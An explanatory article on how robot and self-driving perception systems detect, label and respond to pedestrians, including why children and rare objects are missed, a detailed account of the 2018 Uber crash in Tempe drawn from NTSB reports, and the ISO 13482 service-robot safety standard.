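# How robots misperceive rare and adversarial inputs, and why children may be missed or treated as obstacles

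## How does a robot detect a person?

Robot perception is the software that uses sensor readings to work out what objects are around a robot, where they are and how they are moving. Self-driving cars, delivery robots and humanoid robots all depend on it. It mostly uses models that learned from examples, such as street images and laser scans in which people had marked the objects by hand. These models tend to do well on things that appeared often in their examples, but they do worse on rare things and on inputs that someone has altered to deceive them. They can also miss some groups of people more often than others. An error can be fatal if it involves a child in the road, whereas misreading a traffic cone may only delay the robot by a few seconds.

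Cars have the best-documented systems. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is convenient to follow because its developers publish the design of every stage.

### From the sensors to the brakes

When a man steps off the kerb ahead of a car, a camera records him in colour and fine detail, but a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. This produces a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of dots marking where the pulses hit something. Radar works in much the same way with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it also measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in the returning wave's frequency (the Doppler effect).

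Cars often carry many of these sensors. An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras in its driving system, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how Waymo's newest robotaxis feed camera, lidar and radar data into one model. Companies disagree about which sensors a car needs. Tesla uses only cameras, but *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that a Waymo executive considers lidar and radar important to safety "under all conditions".

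The sensor data go to a detector, a model that locates objects and gives each one a class and a confidence score. Autoware's *Perception component design* lists twelve possible classes, including PEDESTRIAN, BICYCLE, ANIMAL and UNKNOWN. For the man at the kerb, the detector might output a box 0.6 metres wide and 1.8 metres tall, the box's position, the class PEDESTRIAN and a score of 0.81.

That entry describes a single instant. The tracker receives successive lists of detections and links the entries that belong to the same object, which gives the man an identity number and a velocity. The tracker in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* takes up to 12 streams of detections, publishes its results ten times a second, and keeps an object on its list when one detector briefly misses it. A path predictor then combines the tracked objects with a detailed map and outputs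 the routes each object may take, with a probability for each route.

The planner receives these predictions along with the map, the traffic lights and the car's own motion. Autoware's *Planning component design* describes the planner's output as a trajectory, which gives a position and speed for every tenth of a second, usually over the next ten seconds. If the man's predicted path crosses the car's, the planner reduces the planned speed to zero before the point where they would meet. Finally, in Autoware's *Control component design*, a controller converts the trajectory into a target speed and acceleration, and an adapter looks up how far to press that vehicle's brake pedal to achieve them.

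Most of this chain uses the detector's list without going back to the original images, so the plan doesn't account for a person the detector missed. Autoware also removes the ground from the lidar point cloud and sends the remaining points directly to the planner, which can use them for emergency stops. This class-agnostic detection finds that something occupies space without deciding what it is, so the car may still stop for a pedestrian missing from the list. But many harmless things also occupy space, and Autoware specifically excludes grass, smoke, newspapers and plastic bags from the obstacles its cars should avoid.

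### Systems that learn the whole task

Engineers call this arrangement a modular pipeline. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that it simplifies debugging and lets developers replace one part without changing the others. But errors in early stages carry over into later ones, and *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) gives this as a reason the field has moved toward systems whose parts are trained together.

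The most extreme version is a single network that turns sensor data into steering and speed commands without listing objects in between. Training adjusts the whole network according to how well it drives, so nothing inside it has to correspond to a box around a pedestrian. A humanoid robot can learn to move in the same way, with a network that turns camera images into joint commands. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said the company is adapting its driving model for its humanoid, Optimus.

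"End-to-end" also has a broader meaning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the term to systems that organise their learning around the final driving plan, which may still have plenty of internal structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such system. Training signals flow through the whole model, but it still produces explicit objects, and separate software checks each trajectory before the car follows it. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the usual contrast between the two companies is exaggerated. Even Autoware, which is designed to be modular, now offers a learned planner as an alternative to its rule-based one.

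If an object list survives, an investigator can check whether a pedestrian was on it. Without one, the only visible evidence is that the car failed to slow down, and nobody can directly count how many pedestrians the system missed.

### How a detector produces boxes and scores

The lidar detector in Autoware's *lidar transfusion*, for example, first sorts the point cloud into upright columns, each 24 centimetres square. Its network then proposes 500 boxes, with scores for five classes: car, truck, bus, bicycle and pedestrian. It is a closed-set detector, meaning it can assign only the classes fixed when it was trained, so a deer in the road will get one of those five labels or no box.

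A standing adult fills only a few of these columns, and a small child fills fewer. Detectors are known to be weaker on small objects. Autoware offers an optional second detector for nearby pedestrians and cyclists, with cells half as wide as the default model's.

Many of the 500 boxes land on the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box in each overlapping group and deletes the others. The system then discards any detection that scores below a confidence threshold, which is 0.35 in Autoware's default lidar model and 0.2 in one of its camera models. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that the detector is right 80% of the time. Autoware's design calls for a high threshold on camera-only detection to limit false alarms, but version 2.0.0 does not apply one.

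To find out how well a detector works, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people drew. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ total area the two boxes cover

Say the hand-drawn box is 50 pixels wide and 150 tall. If a predicted box of the same size is 10 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 6,000 of the 9,000 pixels they cover together, which gives an IoU of 0.67. At 20 pixels too far right, the IoU falls to 0.43. Under the matching rule in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of fairness in pedestrian detection, a prediction needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct. The same error lowers the IoU more when a person appears smaller. If the man appeared half as wide and half as tall, a 10-pixel error would be enough to bring the IoU down to 0.43.

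A predicted box that matches a real pedestrian is a true positive (TP). A box that matches nobody is a false positive, or false alarm, and a pedestrian without a matching box is a false negative (FN). The miss rate is the share of people actually present that the detector fails to find:

miss rate = FN ÷ (TP + FN)

The box that was 20 pixels off therefore counts as two errors, a miss and a false alarm, even though the detector responded to the right person.

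### Where to set the threshold

The scores below are for an invented test with 100 pedestrians, but they follow a typical pattern. Most real people score high, most false alarms score low, and the two groups overlap in the middle.

| Confidence score | Boxes on pedestrians | Boxes on anything else |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or higher | 62 | 1 |
| 0.50 to 0.74 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.25 to 0.49 | 11 | 24 |
| Below 0.25 | 4 | 170 |
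| No box at all | 3 | n/a |

With the threshold at 0.50, the detector finds 82 people and misses 18, a miss rate of 18 ÷ (82 + 18), or 18%. It also raises 6 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 cuts the miss rate to 7% but raises the number of false alarms to 30, about a quarter of all the boxes the detector keeps. Three pedestrians never received a box, so changing the threshold cannot recover them.

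Real detectors face the same trade-off. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, trained 44 detectors on a standard set of street images. For each detector, they looked for the threshold at which it missed the fewest clearly visible people within about 22 metres, the distance they allowed for an emergency stop from 30 km/h. At that threshold, even the best detector on this measure produced 0.48 "ghost detections" per image, which are boxes unrelated to any pedestrian. Seven of the detectors still missed one person out of 348 at a threshold of 0.01. The best threshold also varied widely between training runs of the same design, so engineers cannot copy it from one model to the next.

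A phantom that appears in only one image may do no harm, but if it persists in the car's lane, the tracker, predictor and planner treat it as a real person and the car brakes. The driver behind sees an empty road and has no reason to expect the car to stop.

Needless braking can injure people. *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, found that hard braking by Zoox's automated vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. Zoox said that its software may have reacted too cautiously or wrongly anticipated a collision. A low confidence threshold is a different fault, but it poses the same danger to the vehicles behind.

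### Three ways to fail a pedestrian

The simplest failure is that the system does not detect the person. No box around the person scores above the confidence threshold, and unless some other check detects an obstacle of any kind, the car drives as though the road were clear. The miss rate is meant to measure this failure.

A system can also detect a person but assign the wrong class. The box is in the right place, but its label is "bicycle" or "unknown", and later stages use that label to predict how the object will move. A test that accepts only pedestrian labels includes this person in its miss rate, even though the car has detected something in its path to brake for.

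Finally, a car can give a person the correct box and label but still respond badly, because the predictor wrongly forecasts that the person will stay on the kerb or the planner brakes too late. This can happen even if the detector scores perfectly in every test.

An accident can involve both a wrong label and a bad response after the software has registered the danger. In Tempe, the NTSB found, the Uber car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, as she walked her bicycle across the road. The system then labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never a pedestrian. It located her directly in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact, but then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second.

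### Rare, out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

Waymo gives a vehicle on fire as an example of a rare input. Detecting the vehicle is only part of the problem, because turning around may be sensible even if the lanes beside the fire are clear.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those in the model's training data. Fog is common in many cities, but a foggy street is out of distribution for a detector trained only on images from clear days. Something rare on real streets can also be in distribution. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that can generate an encounter with an elephant, and elephants would be in distribution for a model trained on enough of those scenes.

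Even a carefully chosen threshold is less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies that tuned thresholds on one set of images and then applied them in different conditions, including fog. Neither approach could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions. The 7% in the worked example would apply to that test and might change in different weather.

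An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model err. For example, an attacker might print a T-shirt with a pattern computed to push the wearer's pedestrian score below the threshold, though passers-by would still see a person in a loud shirt. An attacker can keep trying patterns until one works, whereas fog occurs regardless of the detector's weaknesses. A low miss rate on ordinary pedestrians is therefore weak evidence of safety against adversarial inputs.

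## What happens when a child is treated as an obstacle?

What happens depends on how the robot responds to obstacles. A robot vacuum that stops for anything in front of it will stop for a toddler, even if its software cannot tell a toddler from a chair leg. A self-driving car can't stop for every object beside the road, so its software has to predict which ones will move into its path. If the software treats a child on the kerb as a fixed object, the car carries on at full speed and may not have room to stop if the child runs out.

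### What the label changes

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the Tempe crash, explains how Uber's path predictor used an object's class. The system normally gave an object labelled as a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and it could give a bicycle the same goal. The predictor combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to produce several possible paths.

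The software assigned no goal to an object it labelled "other". It treated the object as stationary and considered it a possible obstacle only if it was already directly in the car's path. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still forecast that such a person would cross, but only from their measured speed, and only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

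The class also affects how much room a planner should leave. A car can safely pass close to a bollard, but a child standing in the same spot might step sideways. One cautious method is to work out everywhere an object could reach in the next second or two and keep the car out of that area. A bollard stays put, but a child running at 3 metres per second could be 3 metres away in any direction after one second. If that area reaches into the car's lane and the car can't move over, it has to slow down before the child moves.

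A robot can predict some movement without classifying the object. Its tracker can measure the object's velocity and project its path, which is enough to forecast that something already heading for the road will enter it. But a child standing still has no velocity to project. Until the child moves, a planner that works from an object list has little except the class to distinguish the child from a bollard.

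### A child at the kerb

A car's braking distance is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration. At 13.4 m/s (30 mph) with braking at 7 m/s², the limit in Uber's software, this gives:

13.4² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 12.8 metres

The car also travels 13.4 metres for every second before it brakes, so a one-second delay more than doubles the distance it needs to stop.

Suppose a child is standing 3 metres to the side of the car's path. When the car is 20 metres away, the child runs towards the road at 3 m/s. The car takes half a second to respond to any movement its software treats as a danger, then brakes at 7 m/s². The table compares three labels for the same child. The numbers and driving rules are invented, and real planners use more elaborate rules.

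| Label | Driving rule | Speed when the child starts running | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Slow down in advance | 8 m/s | 4.0 + 4.6 = 8.6 m | Stops 11.4 m short |
| Adult | Keep speed, brake if the person moves towards the road | 13.4 m/s | 6.7 + 12.8 = 19.5 m | Stops 0.5 m short |
| Static object | Keep speed, brake if the object is in the car's path | 13.4 m/s | 20.1 + 12.8 = 32.9 m | Hits the child at 13.4 m/s |

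In the last row, the car doesn't respond until the child enters its path, one second after the child starts to run. The brakes would come on half a second later, but by then the car has covered the whole 20 metres.

When the child is labeled as an adult, the car only just stops in time. With another tenth of a second's delay, it would still be moving at about 3.5 m/s (13 km/h) when it reached the child.

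If the software tracked the velocity of unidentified objects, it could predict the child's path as soon as the child started running, and the result for "static object" would be close to the result for "adult". That result still could not match the one for "child", because the car that classified the child as "child" slowed down while the child was still standing.

A car that slowed this much for every adult on a pavement would be nearly useless in a city, which is a good reason to distinguish children from adults. In 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise faced controversy over whether its cars took enough extra care around children. The distinction helps only if the detector finds the child, and in some studies detectors have missed a larger share of children than of adults.

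### How robot makers treat people

Many commercial robots don't distinguish people from other objects. For *From complexity to commercial readiness* (2025), two researchers at Rutgers University interviewed 16 roboticists with industry experience, who had worked on 12 robots between them. Five of these robots couldn't tell a person from an obstacle. They were a robot vacuum, two four-legged robots, a warehouse robot and a humanoid. Another five had a single class for people: two warehouse robots, a four-legged robot, a robot that follows a person around, and a self-driving vehicle. The other two, both self-driving vehicles, distinguished between kinds of people.

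Some of the engineers argued that a robot doesn't need to detect people to be safe. "To be safe, we just need to avoid all types of obstacles," one said. Another described a robot that stops for anything in front of it, waits for the obstacle to move, and eventually looks for another route.

This approach relies on class-agnostic detection, so it can still work when a person detector fails. A warehouse engineer told the researchers that stacked boxes often hide all but a person's head or another body part, which causes many missed detections.

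Two engineers in logistics wanted to avoid the problem by keeping people out of the robots' area, which they expected to improve productivity as well as safety. But another engineer pointed out that self-driving cars can't be fenced off from people.

The engineers who favoured detecting people argued that a robot needs to know what can move, and how. One company's robots detect people and give them the right of way, while a simpler layer of software stops the robot if anything gets too close. This stopping rule still applies when the detector misses a person, so that person has some protection.

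A stopping rule also makes some jobs impossible. One engineer said that a robot meant to interact with people can't halt whenever somebody comes within a metre of it.

Engineers working on self-driving cars made the most detailed case for finer classes. They wanted to separate police officers from construction workers, because a car may have to obey one and not the other. They also wanted to recognise people on scooters and skateboards, who move very differently from people on foot. One engineer described children as "even less predictable than adults and harder to see".

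Classifying an object improves safety only if the planner uses the label. One engineer said his company's robots could already label people but didn't behave any differently when they did.

The two camps often had different machines in mind. A robot moving at 2 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s² stops in one metre, so it can usually wait until something is close before braking. The car in the example above has to predict, because it needs almost 13 metres to stop even if it reacts instantly.

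The interviews are better evidence of how engineers think than of how common each design is, so the split of five, five and two can't be used to estimate the share of all robots that treat people as obstacles. The researchers invited about 25 people, mostly through their own professional networks, and all 16 who agreed were men. Ten had worked in warehousing or logistics, where companies can control who enters the building. The researchers also withheld the robots' names, and their table of robot types adds up to 14, although the text gives 12.

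### The crash in Tempe

The pedestrian who died in Tempe was a 49-year-old woman, but the same faults could have killed a child. At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, she was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk. She was crossing from the left of Uber's car, which was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 20 m/s (44 mph).

The NTSB reconstructed the software's output from the car's records. The table combines the NTSB's final report with its more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*.

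| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
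| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Whenever the software changed its label for the woman, it stopped using her tracking history. A tracker calculates velocity by comparing an object's positions over time, and after each change the software had only one position. It usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software made a different error. It assigned anything labeled "vehicle" or "bicycle" the goal of following the lane, so it predicted that she would travel alongside the car. None of its forecasts had her walking across the road, as she was. The NTSB found that Uber had not designed the system to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

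At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. The software had just labelled her "other" again, so it treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her to the right. She was walking from left to right, so this plan would have steered the car into her path.

Three tenths of a second later, she was fully in the car's path and the car could no longer steer around her. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and could increase it by only 5 m/s² each second. Reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds were left. Local police estimated that the car itself could have braked at about 9 m/s² on that road.

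The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had also intended this delay to give the human operator time to take over, but the software gave her no warning. After that second, the software still could not avoid the collision within its limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (17 m/s).

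The bad forecasts lost the car more time than the much-discussed second of suppressed braking that followed them. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres from the point of collision. Stopping from 20 m/s at 7 m/s² takes about 29 metres, or a little over 40 if the braking builds up as slowly as Uber's limit required. A correct forecast at that moment would have left plenty of room to stop.

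Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes. It also removed the one-second suppression, allowed hard braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and let the braking build up four times as fast. Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off whenever its system was driving, now stayed on.

Uber then ran its own simulation, feeding the sensor data from the crash through the new version of the software. Uber reported that the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also included other improvements, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the tracking history would have helped on its own.

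The NTSB's official probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, rather than the software. It attributed this failure to her phone, which had distracted her throughout the trip. She had looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

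The NTSB also listed contributing factors. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, supervised its operators poorly, and did too little to stop them from growing complacent about the automation. The NTSB attributed all three failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight of automated vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department.

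The NTSB did address the labels in its separate findings. It found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of a system that could not correctly classify the woman or predict her path. Uber was relying on the operator to catch this sort of error, and a robot without an operator needs some other safeguard.

### What ISO 13482 asks of service robots

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that work among people in homes, shops and public buildings. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, dates from 2014, and ISO confirmed it in 2020. As of mid-2026, ISO listed its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, as a final draft awaiting approval.

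The 2014 edition sets out hazards that manufacturers must reduce to an acceptable level. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) notes that these hazards include the robot's motion, its incorrect autonomous decisions, and people's lack of awareness that a robot is nearby. Manufacturers are expected to make the design as safe as they can, add protective measures, and tell users about the remaining risks. The measures include limits on speed and force, emergency stops, and monitoring of the space around the robot.

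A robot can monitor the space around it without a person detector. Commonly, it slows down when anything enters an outer zone and stops when anything enters an inner one. It responds to a child as it would to a chair, which protects the child provided the sensors can detect low objects and the zones are large enough to allow for a child who is running.

The standard gives less guidance on what happens if the robot hits someone. ISO warned in the 2014 edition that at the time there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury in collisions.

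*Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) reports later tests in which mobile robots weighing 80 to 200 kg and moving at up to 1.66 m/s struck dummies representing children aged six and ten. The measurements indicated a low probability of injury. The article still describes mobile robots as particularly dangerous for children, elderly people and people with limited mobility, because of their weight, height and speed. It also warns that injury measures borrowed from car crashes may not suit them.

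The same three researchers, Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard (2021), argue in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* that the 2014 edition of the standard lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. In their view, it implicitly assumes that public spaces present the same hazards as homes and offices. They name three differences: crowds, social rules about how close to come to other people, and misbehaviour. A group of children pushing a robot to see what it does would be an example of misbehaviour. They call for ISO either to fill these gaps or to write a separate standard.

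*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), which covers robots for a library, a park and a pedestrian underpass, supports part of this criticism. The project used the 2014 edition as a core standard for its library robot, but concluded that public spaces raise problems that ordinary industrial standards don't cover and may need stricter safety measures.

The draft of the new edition that went out for voting, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), extends the standard to robots in professional as well as personal service. It has separate clauses on collisions, autonomous decisions and people's awareness of robots, each with its own testing requirements. It also tells manufacturers to consider whether standard data, such as the speeds at which people approach machinery, suit a robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". But a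 child passing a delivery robot isn't one of its intended users. The draft also excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h and sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic, so it offers little guidance for a delivery robot crossing a street.

Stopping a humanoid may not make it safe, because it has to keep balancing and, unlike a wheeled robot, can fall on whoever is next to it when its power is cut. ISO is developing a separate standard for industrial robots that balance, including humanoids. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028.

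## Why do detectors fail on rare objects?

A car can slow down in advance for a child only if its detector finds the child and applies the right label. Detectors find and label rare classes much less reliably than common ones. Rare classes provide fewer training examples, and standard training methods can worsen the effect of this shortage. Many rare objects are also small or closely resemble common ones.

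### Too few examples

nuScenes, a public dataset widely used in driving research, contains 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each, which is less than six hours of driving. Researchers sort its labelled objects into 18 classes, and the most common class has 1,670 times as many labels as the least common.

The usual nuScenes test hides this imbalance. It leaves out some rare classes, such as strollers and debris, and merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into a single "pedestrian" class. Most of these pedestrians are adults, so a detector can score well on this class while recognising almost no children.

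Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, retrained several detectors on all 18 classes and scored each class separately by average precision (AP). Each confidence threshold gives a recall, the share of real objects found, and a precision, the share of boxes that are correct. AP is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a box as correct if its centre was within a set distance of the object's centre, and averaged the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

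The lidar detector CenterPoint scored an average precision (AP) of 76.4 on classes with more than 50,000 labelled examples and 3.5 on classes with fewer than 5,000. It scored 86.3 on adults and 0.1 on children. AP falls when a detector misses a child, but also when it labels a child as an adult or puts "child" boxes where there are no children, so the score of 0.1 does not mean CenterPoint failed to notice 99.9% of the children.

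Rare classes can also be more varied than common ones. Vo, Vo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemLT3D* that debris might be a ladder, a trash container or fallen cargo. Each kind of debris therefore has even fewer examples than the class as a whole. According to Peri and colleagues, robots that fetch household items for elderly people face a similar problem.

### How common examples dominate training

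Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that grows as its answers get worse. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. If p is 0.99, the loss is about 0.01, and if p is 0.1, the loss is 2.3. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced RetinaNet, a camera detector that classifies about 100,000 candidate boxes in every image, nearly all of which contain only background.

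Each easy background box adds very little loss, but together they can outweigh everything else. Lin and colleagues addressed this with the focal loss:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln(p)

The extra factor shrinks the loss on examples the network already gets right, and γ (gamma) controls how strongly. In the paper's experiments, γ = 2 worked best. At that setting, the loss falls by a factor of 100 when p is 0.9, but by at most a factor of 4 when p is 0.5 or lower.

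Suppose an image has 100,000 background boxes with p = 0.99 and 10 boxes on a child with p = 0.1:

| Loss | Total from background | Total from the child | Child's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1,005 | 23 | 2% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.1 | 18.7 | 99% |

Cross-entropy mostly trains the network to be slightly more certain about empty road, whereas nearly all of the training signal from focal loss goes towards recognising the child.

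Focal loss mainly solves the imbalance between objects and background. On COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, replacing a weighted cross-entropy with focal loss raised RetinaNet's AP from 31.1 to 34.0. But CenterPoint already used a version of focal loss when it scored 0.1 on children.

Detectors fail on rare objects partly because reweighting examples can't supply information that the sensor didn't capture. If 990 adults and 10 children had lidar points that looked exactly alike, cross-entropy would be lowest when the network gave each of them a 1% probability of being a child. With a confidence threshold of 0.2, the detector would never output the label "child".

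Engineers can show the network each child 50 times during training, which raises that probability to 34%. But the probability also rises for the 990 adults, so at the same threshold the detector reports all 1,000 people as children. Peri and colleagues note that oversampling rare classes leads to more false alarms. Turning off oversampling for the last few rounds of training raised CenterPoint's rare-class score from 4.3 to 7.4, but lowered its common-class score from 77.1 to 73.8.

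### Mistaking a child for an adult

Peri and colleagues consider it a milder error to label a child as an adult than to miss the child entirely. The kerb example in the previous section supports this view, since the car that classified the child as an adult still stopped just in time.

Their test therefore scores each class at three levels of strictness:

- The strict level is ordinary AP, so a "child" box on an adult is a false alarm.
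- The middle level ignores "child" boxes that land on adults or other kinds of pedestrian. A "child" box on a car or a traffic cone is still a false alarm.
- The lenient level ignores "child" boxes on any labelled object, and counts only those that match nothing.

This allowance affects only the adult score, where a box that labels a child "adult" no longer counts as a false alarm. The child still counts as missed in the child score.

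TransFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, scored 4.0 on children at the strict level with an added filter based on camera detections. Its score rose to 25.1 at the middle level but only to 25.8 at the lenient level, so its "child" boxes fell on other pedestrians far more often than on cars or cones. CenterPoint without the filter scored 0.1 at all three levels. Either it hardly ever labeled a real child as a child, or it produced too many "child" boxes that matched no object.

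Detectors most often confused rare classes with the most common class in their group, which for pedestrians is adults. Some of this confusion may come from the analysis, which matched boxes to objects up to 2 metres away, so a box around a parent could be matched to a child holding their hand.

### Objects outside the class list

A child at least has a class in nuScenes. A deer may have none, and a closed-set detector can't add one.

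Many classifiers turn their raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability of class i = e^(score of class i) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a classifier knows only bicycles, pedestrians and cars, and a deer gets raw scores of 3, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into 84% bicycle, 11% pedestrian and 4% car. If the scores were −7, −9 and −10, the probabilities would be the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The deer could be a very poor match for all three classes and still be classified as a bicycle with 84% confidence.

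Other detectors, including RetinaNet and CenterPoint, score each class separately with a sigmoid function. A raw score of −7 becomes a probability of about 0.1% regardless of the other classes' scores, so every class can score low at once. Peri and colleagues needed separate scores because they trained their detectors to label the same object as a child, a pedestrian and an object, and with softmax, raising the probability of one label would have lowered the others.

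Separate scores can still give the wrong result. A deer with thin legs and a long body may resemble a bicycle closely enough to get a high bicycle score. Engineers have developed other scores to flag unfamiliar inputs, but these are sometimes wrong too.

A softmax detector can also include "background" as a class. It then doesn't have to label the deer a bicycle, but if "background" scores highest, it draws no box around the deer.

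### Objects that training treats as background

Training can teach a detector to ignore an object. When Lin and colleagues trained RetinaNet, they treated a candidate box as background if its overlap (IoU) with every labelled object was below 0.4. If the strollers in the training images are unlabelled, this rule trains the detector to treat them as background.

Focal loss can make missing labels more harmful. A partly trained network may give an unlabeled stroller a high score because it looks like an object. Without a label, that score counts as an error, and focal loss concentrates training on large errors. The loss is calculated the same way whether the example is difficult or an annotator failed to label it.

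*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a test for objects that standard class lists leave out. It contains 1,500 real driving scenes with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes, including dogs, strollers and traffic cones. Each object had to be blocking the car's possible path or about to block it. It also had to belong to an uncommon class or be an unusual example of a common one.

Most of the scenes in CODA came from ONCE, a dataset of a million. The researchers grouped nearby lidar points into clusters, without deciding what each cluster was. They then removed clusters that matched buildings, vegetation and other background, along with objects that an existing detector had already recognised. This left about 10% of the scenes for people to check, and 1,057 of those went into CODA.

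The highest-scoring detector was a RetinaNet trained on BDD100K, another driving dataset. Its recall, averaged over a range of IoU thresholds, was 12.8% on CODA and 40.4% on BDD100K images. Any box in the right place counted toward the 12.8%, whatever its label, so wrong labels don't explain the drop. With a minimum IoU of 0.5, the detector found 58% of the objects from common classes and 18% of those from novel classes.

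Li and colleagues also tested ORE, a detector designed to mark unfamiliar objects as "unknown". At the same IoU, it found fewer than 8% of the objects from novel classes.

These figures probably exaggerate how often detectors miss rare objects in ordinary driving. The selection process excluded objects that one detector could already recognise, so the rest were harder than average. Cones and barriers make up most of CODA, so its overall score is a poor measure of how well detectors recognise dogs.

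Lidar registered many of the objects that the camera detectors missed. In the part of CODA that the researchers selected entirely by hand, their clustering method found 45% of large objects at an IoU of 0.5, while Faster R-CNN, a standard camera detector, found 8%. This supports running class-agnostic detection alongside a detector with a fixed class list.

### Relying on the surroundings

Detectors also use an object's surroundings to identify it. Vo and colleagues give the example of police officers and construction workers, who may wear the same reflective vests. A street corner suggests a police officer, and a building site suggests a construction worker.

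Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, tried cropping the camera image around each of CenterPoint's boxes and classifying each crop in isolation. The average score across all classes fell from 39.2 to 34.0, which the researchers attribute to the loss of context. The drop came from the more common classes, but the score for rare classes rose slightly, from 3.5 to 4.3.

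Context did help rare classes in FOMO-3D, a detector from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) included a step that compares each object with the others in the scene, partly because children in the street are often with adults. Removing this step lowered the rare-class score from 27.6 to 24.8.

Such a cue becomes a shortcut when the network relies on it instead of the object's own appearance. A child who has run ahead of their parents no longer has an adult beside them, and that may be when the car most needs to recognise the child. The same goes for a stroller that has rolled away from whoever was pushing it, and Peri and colleagues cite unattended strollers as a reason detecting the adult isn't always enough.

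### Small and distant objects

The best version of RetinaNet scored 24.1 on small objects in COCO and 51.2 on large ones. When Lin and colleagues tested one version with the shorter side of the image doubled from 400 to 800 pixels, its score for small objects rose from 11.6 to 20.2, while its score for large objects barely changed. A lack of pixels therefore explains much of the weakness on small objects. The larger images took more than twice as long to process.

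Lidar has a similar limitation, because a small or distant object returns fewer points. Ma and colleagues compared results for objects nearer and farther than 30 metres. Their own detector's score fell from 90.2 for near adults to 63.9 for far ones, and from 37.0 for near children to 1.5 for far ones. Children's smaller bodies may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

Uber's car in Tempe would have needed about thirty metres just to brake, so a car at that speed has to recognise a child from farther away, where the detector scored close to zero.

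Distance doesn't affect every rare class this much. The same detector scored 42.0 on near strollers and 40.5 on far ones.

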